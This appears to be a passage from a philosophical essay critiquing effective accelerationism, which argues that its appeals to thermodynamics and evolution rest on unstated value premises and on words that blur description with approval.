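*The Beginning and the End* defends "thermoethics", an ethics based on how energy flows through the cosmos. It argues that the issue is how to commit what Moore called the naturalistic fallacy, not whether we can avoid it, and it distinguishes a good way of committing it from a bad one. But telling the two apart requires a standard, and if that standard also came from nature, the same question would arise about it. The paper also concedes that during a crisis it is hard to know whether one is heading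 for destruction or for something better. This is a serious drawback in an ethics, since people need guidance most in a crisis.

By the time Moore wrote, people had been drawing morals from science for decades. Nautilus' *The Idea of Entropy Has Led Us Astray* argues that Darwin's theory and thermodynamics together gave a society committed to laissez-faire competition its "ur-myth about the universe". In that myth, the world slides towards cold disorder unless creatures rescue it by competing to get ahead. The July notes combine the same two sciences to support much the same economics.

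Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist who had championed Darwin, rejected this use of evolution in "Evolution and Ethics", an 1893 lecture at Oxford. He argued that evolution might explain how our good and evil tendencies arose, but gave us no new reason to prefer the good ones, because the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. In his view, society makes ethical progress by combating the "cosmic process", not by imitating it.

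One objection is that people are part of nature, so whatever they do to combat the process is also part of it. Huxley accepted this in a note to the published lecture. He compared ethics to a steam engine's governor, which is part of the engine and stops it from running too fast. The governor is a negative feedback device, like the thermostat that Land's runaway circuit escapes. If Huxley is right, a law that slows AI is as natural as the AI, and anyone who wants to follow the universe still has to choose which part to follow.

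### Four arguments and what they leave out

The founders and their supporters offer at least four arguments for helping technocapital. Each starts from a factual claim and needs a value premise to reach its conclusion. A founder stated that premise only for the last argument, in the first tenet of the May post.

| Claim of fact | Value premise it needs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The universe favours civilizations that capture more energy | People should bring about whatever the universe favours | People should help civilizations capture more energy |
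| Nobody can stop technocapital | People should embrace whatever they cannot stop | People should embrace technocapital |
| Groups that slow down lose to groups that don't | Our group should do whatever it takes to survive | Our group should accelerate |
| Technocapital preserves consciousness better than any alternative | People should preserve consciousness | People should support technocapital |

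*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) makes the first argument more bluntly than the founders did. It considers halting the growth of computing to spare the biosphere and answers with "an unequivocal no", because the growth of complex systems is one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe". "Imperative" can mean a necessity or a command, and the "no" follows only if it means a command. The paper also holds that open systems evolve to maximize the dissipation of energy, yet it recommends faster AI development because advanced AI could radically reduce the heat that civilization gives off. Anyone who took dissipation for a command would want more heat. The recommendation makes sense only if a livable planet is worth having, which thermodynamics cannot establish.

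Even if nature preferred unchecked growth, people wouldn't have to share the preference. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that they never shared nature's "penchant for infant death". For most of history about half of all children died before they grew up, and few people would accept a premise that made it wrong to vaccinate them. The essay adds that nature's preference can't be very strong if we can choose whether to follow it. This is a little hasty, because a slight bias can leave individuals free and still decide what happens over a million years. But it is hard to see why people should feel bound by such a bias today.

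At least one sympathizer openly accepted the missing premise. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), the writer agrees that "we should align with the will of the universe". A few lines later he says that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. He shares the founders' moral conclusion but doubts that their physics goes far enough, which suggests he didn't get the conclusion from the physics.

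The second argument, from inevitability, is popular among people who build AI. Sifted quotes Arturo de Pablo, the founder of an AI start-up in Madrid, who calls the EU's AI legislation "complete nonsense" and says that nobody can stop the creation of more powerful models, "regardless of regulation". Even if he is right, the argument still needs the premise that people should speed up whatever they can't stop. Nobody can stop ageing, but that is no reason to take up smoking and age faster. The closest respectable view is the Stoic teaching that people should willingly accept whatever they can't change, but accepting old age doesn't oblige anyone to hasten it.

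A more sensible premise is that people shouldn't waste effort on the impossible. This favours preparation. A town that can't stop a flood, for example, can build walls and move its hospital uphill. De Pablo seems to have something like this in mind, since he expects research to find solutions along the way. The premise supports doing that research, but it gives no reason to endorse technocapital, just as it gives the town no reason to want a bigger flood.

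emptywheel's *Techbro Theories Of Everything* recalls Hannah Arendt's observation that the Nazis claimed to follow and speed up the laws of nature, and the Communists the laws of history. The comparison is harsh, and it proves nothing about how supporters of e/acc would behave. It does show that two movements that were at war with each other could each use this form of argument, so the form alone can't tell us which process deserves our help.

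### Survival and consciousness

The argument about competition, summarized in the slogan "accelerate or die," is different because most groups already want to survive. It is prudential advice, meaning advice on how to get something people want.

*Hume Was Right*, a personal essay on physics and values, argues that such advice only describes what a civilization must do if it wants to last: keep itself supplied with energy and defend what it has built, whatever else it cares about. The essay calls this "Not an ought — a prerequisite" and concludes that Hume's gap between facts and values is intact. A community of pacifists might understand the prerequisite and still prefer being conquered to fighting. They would be accepting terrible consequences without making any mistake about physics.

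For everyone else, the advice depends on the claim that speed helps a group survive. The founders contrasted adaptation with "static equilibrium", but someone who wants to delay one dangerous technology isn't proposing to freeze civilization. Delay can also be the safer strategy in a competition. Suppose one country grows by 4 per cent a year with a 2 per cent annual risk of a ruinous accident, while its rival grows by 3 per cent with a risk of 0.5 per cent. After fifty years without such an accident, the first country would be about 7.1 times its original size and the second about 4.4 times. But the first would have only a 36 per cent chance of avoiding an accident for that long, compared with 78 per cent for the second. The faster country might still conquer the slower one in the meantime. Which danger is greater depends on the technology and the rivals.

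It also matters who survives. In the founders' account, the competitors are meta-organisms, such as companies and states. A company that replaces all its employees with machines may survive for another century, but the employees still lose their jobs. If competition eventually favours states and companies without people, "accelerate or die" is poor advice for humans.

The fourth argument's conclusion follows from its two premises, and its value premise is widely shared. Studio Dirt describes e/acc's answer to accelerating technology as building "systems of stewardship" that let consciousness survive in whatever form comes next, and longtermists want something similar. A commenter quoted under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* goes further and claims that utilitarian effective altruists more or less have to agree that humanity isn't special and that maximizing consciousness is good.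 That overstates the agreement, because utilitarians want to maximize well-being. They would object to creating a billion minds in constant pain, even though those minds would add a great deal of consciousness to the universe.

The problem is the factual claim. In the same discussion, one reader thinks the first human-level AI is unlikely to be conscious, which gives people who want to preserve the light of consciousness a reason not to rush. Another replies that conscious systems probably have an advantage, since evolution produced our abilities by way of consciousness, though he doubts that fun or happiness gives much of one. A third wants evidence from both sides. The evolutionary argument is only suggestive, because engineers may be able to reproduce an ability without copying how it evolved, as they did when they built aircraft that don't flap their wings.

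A person who relied on the fourth argument would therefore support technocapital as long as the evidence suggested that it would preserve consciousness, and would want to slow it down if the evidence changed. Because this position depends on whether machines can be conscious, he would also pay for research into that question, which the founders told readers not to worry about.

Molly White, in Citation Needed, attributes a looser version of the argument to e/acc: acceleration is the only ethical choice because its hypothetical benefits far outweigh the risks. This version also depends on facts, but it is much harder to refute. A one-in-a-million chance of creating a trillion happy lives has the same expected value as creating a million for certain, and a supporter who needs a higher value can always imagine more lives. White's complaint that e/acc can justify nearly any course of action is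 fair when the benefits have no upper limit. She makes the same complaint about effective altruism.

### Words with two senses

The missing premises are easy to overlook partly because several words in the July notes can either describe or praise.

| Word | Neutral sense | Approving sense | Phrase in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| favors | makes more probable | prefers | "the universe exponentially favors" |
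| optimal | scoring highest on a given measure | best | "more optimal" |
| utility | usefulness for a given purpose | benefit | "converting it to utility" |
| fitness | number of offspring | excellence | "average fitness" |
| higher | more of something, or with more levels | superior | "our higher form of intelligence" |

Beff Jezos and bayeslord noticed some of this. They explained in brackets that "favors" referred to probability, put "more optimal" in quotation marks and added "thermodynamically speaking". emptywheel thinks such phrases are harmless as descriptions of England's equations, but warns that reasoning from a metaphor is unsafe. The post gives the example of a childhood encyclopedia that showed an atom as a basketball in the middle of the United States with ping-pong balls on the coasts. The picture was a fair illustration of size, but it didn't help when someone asked why you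 couldn't squash an atom with so much empty space.

The founders grew less careful as the notes went on. In the second point, they write that matter captures free energy and converts it "to more entropy". Later, when they describe the will of the universe, they write that civilizations convert free energy "to utility". They didn't explain the substitution, but it makes a process that merely happens sound like progress, because people want utility almost by definition and hardly anyone wants entropy for its own sake. Emptywheel asks who gets to decide what "civilizational utility" is.

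The word "fitness" has long misled people. Huxley told his Oxford audience that "fittest" suggested "best". If the hemisphere grew cold again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. They would survive the cold better than the oaks and roses they replaced, but they would not otherwise be better.

"Higher" is perhaps the most ambiguous of the five. "Higher variance" in the notes refers only to quantity. "Higher forms of intelligence" could mean intelligences that solve more problems or ones with more layers of organization, but "conscious/higher-level" makes consciousness part of the meaning. A reader who has agreed that smarter machines will outcompete less intelligent ones can easily come to think that better beings will replace worse ones.

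The effect is clearest in the sentence about the will of the universe, which the founders explain as "leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations". A neutral version might say that supporters of e/acc try to increase the energy that societies capture and the range of problems they can solve, and that the founders think such societies are more likely to exist than others. This version keeps everything testable but drops the will and the word "greater", which implies approval of these societies. It leaves an aim and a forecast, connected in the original only by a colon. Readers of the neutral version will probably ask why the forecast is a reason to share the aim, and the founders don't answer that in the notes.

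### The doctor, the proxy and the best replies

The doctor in the comment under the July notes, who lets his patient die because the universe wills it, applies the first argument strictly. Another commenter made the same point with viruses, arguing that the most virulent strains spread best, so a person who follows the will of the universe should refuse vaccines and design a worse virus.

A defender answered that, according to e/acc, life is the thing worth expanding, so anything that expands life is good and a virus that wipes out humans is bad. The defender denied that e/acc requires people to let things happen because the universe wills them. This is a good reply to the virus example, but it replaces the first argument with something like the fourth, and it doesn't fully answer the comment about the doctor. If the patient is too ill to work again and her treatment costs more than she will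 ever produce, curing her doesn't help life expand and may slightly delay its expansion. A defender who would treat her anyway, as nearly all surely would, also values her for her own sake.

Another critic compared e/acc to a fault that AI researchers call inner misalignment, in which a system trained for one goal ends up pursuing a stand-in for it. People start with many likes and dislikes that they can't fully explain. They notice that something measurable, such as energy use, tends to go along with what they like, and they begin to judge by the measure because it's quicker. Eventually they forget that the measure was a stand-in, and they choose it over what they originally cared about when the two conflict. For example, a hospital might begin counting how quickly it discharges patients because people who recover go home sooner. Managers who then send sick people home to improve the figure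 make the mistake the critic describes.

Verdon gave the charge some support when he preferred energy to pleasure because energy is physical and objective. Those qualities are reasons to use energy as a measure, but they aren't reasons to value it. He also called the loss of consciousness the worst possible outcome, however, so he still cares about at least some of what the measure was supposed to track. The charge fits the slogans about entropy better than his longer explanations.

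The critic expected a committed supporter to reverse the charge by replying that entropy was the goal from the beginning, and that humans went astray when they came to care about love, friendship and their own survival. This ingenious reply works only if the universe has a goal to stray from. The founders define "favors" in terms of probability, and something can be improbable without being an error.

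A better reply is that every ethical theory starts from an unproved value. A utilitarian can't prove that happiness is good, and a Kantian can't prove the dignity of persons to someone who sincerely doubts it. Supporters of e/acc can therefore start from consciousness, or even from growth, and critics can't dismiss them merely for lacking a proof. Supporters can accept Hume's point and still hold such a value, as long as they admit that it is one of their premises.

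A supporter who admits that he starts from growth as a basic value, however, has to defend what it implies about the dying patient, because philosophers test basic values by asking whether they can accept the implications in particular cases. He also has to give up the idea that his opponents are fighting the laws of physics, since they may accept the physics but care about other things. People who disagree about basic values could still agree on practical matters. One reader of Turing Church wrote that he shared most of e/acc's goals and methods but wouldn't use the label, because he took e/acc to be utilitarian and preferred virtue ethics, which starts from good character.
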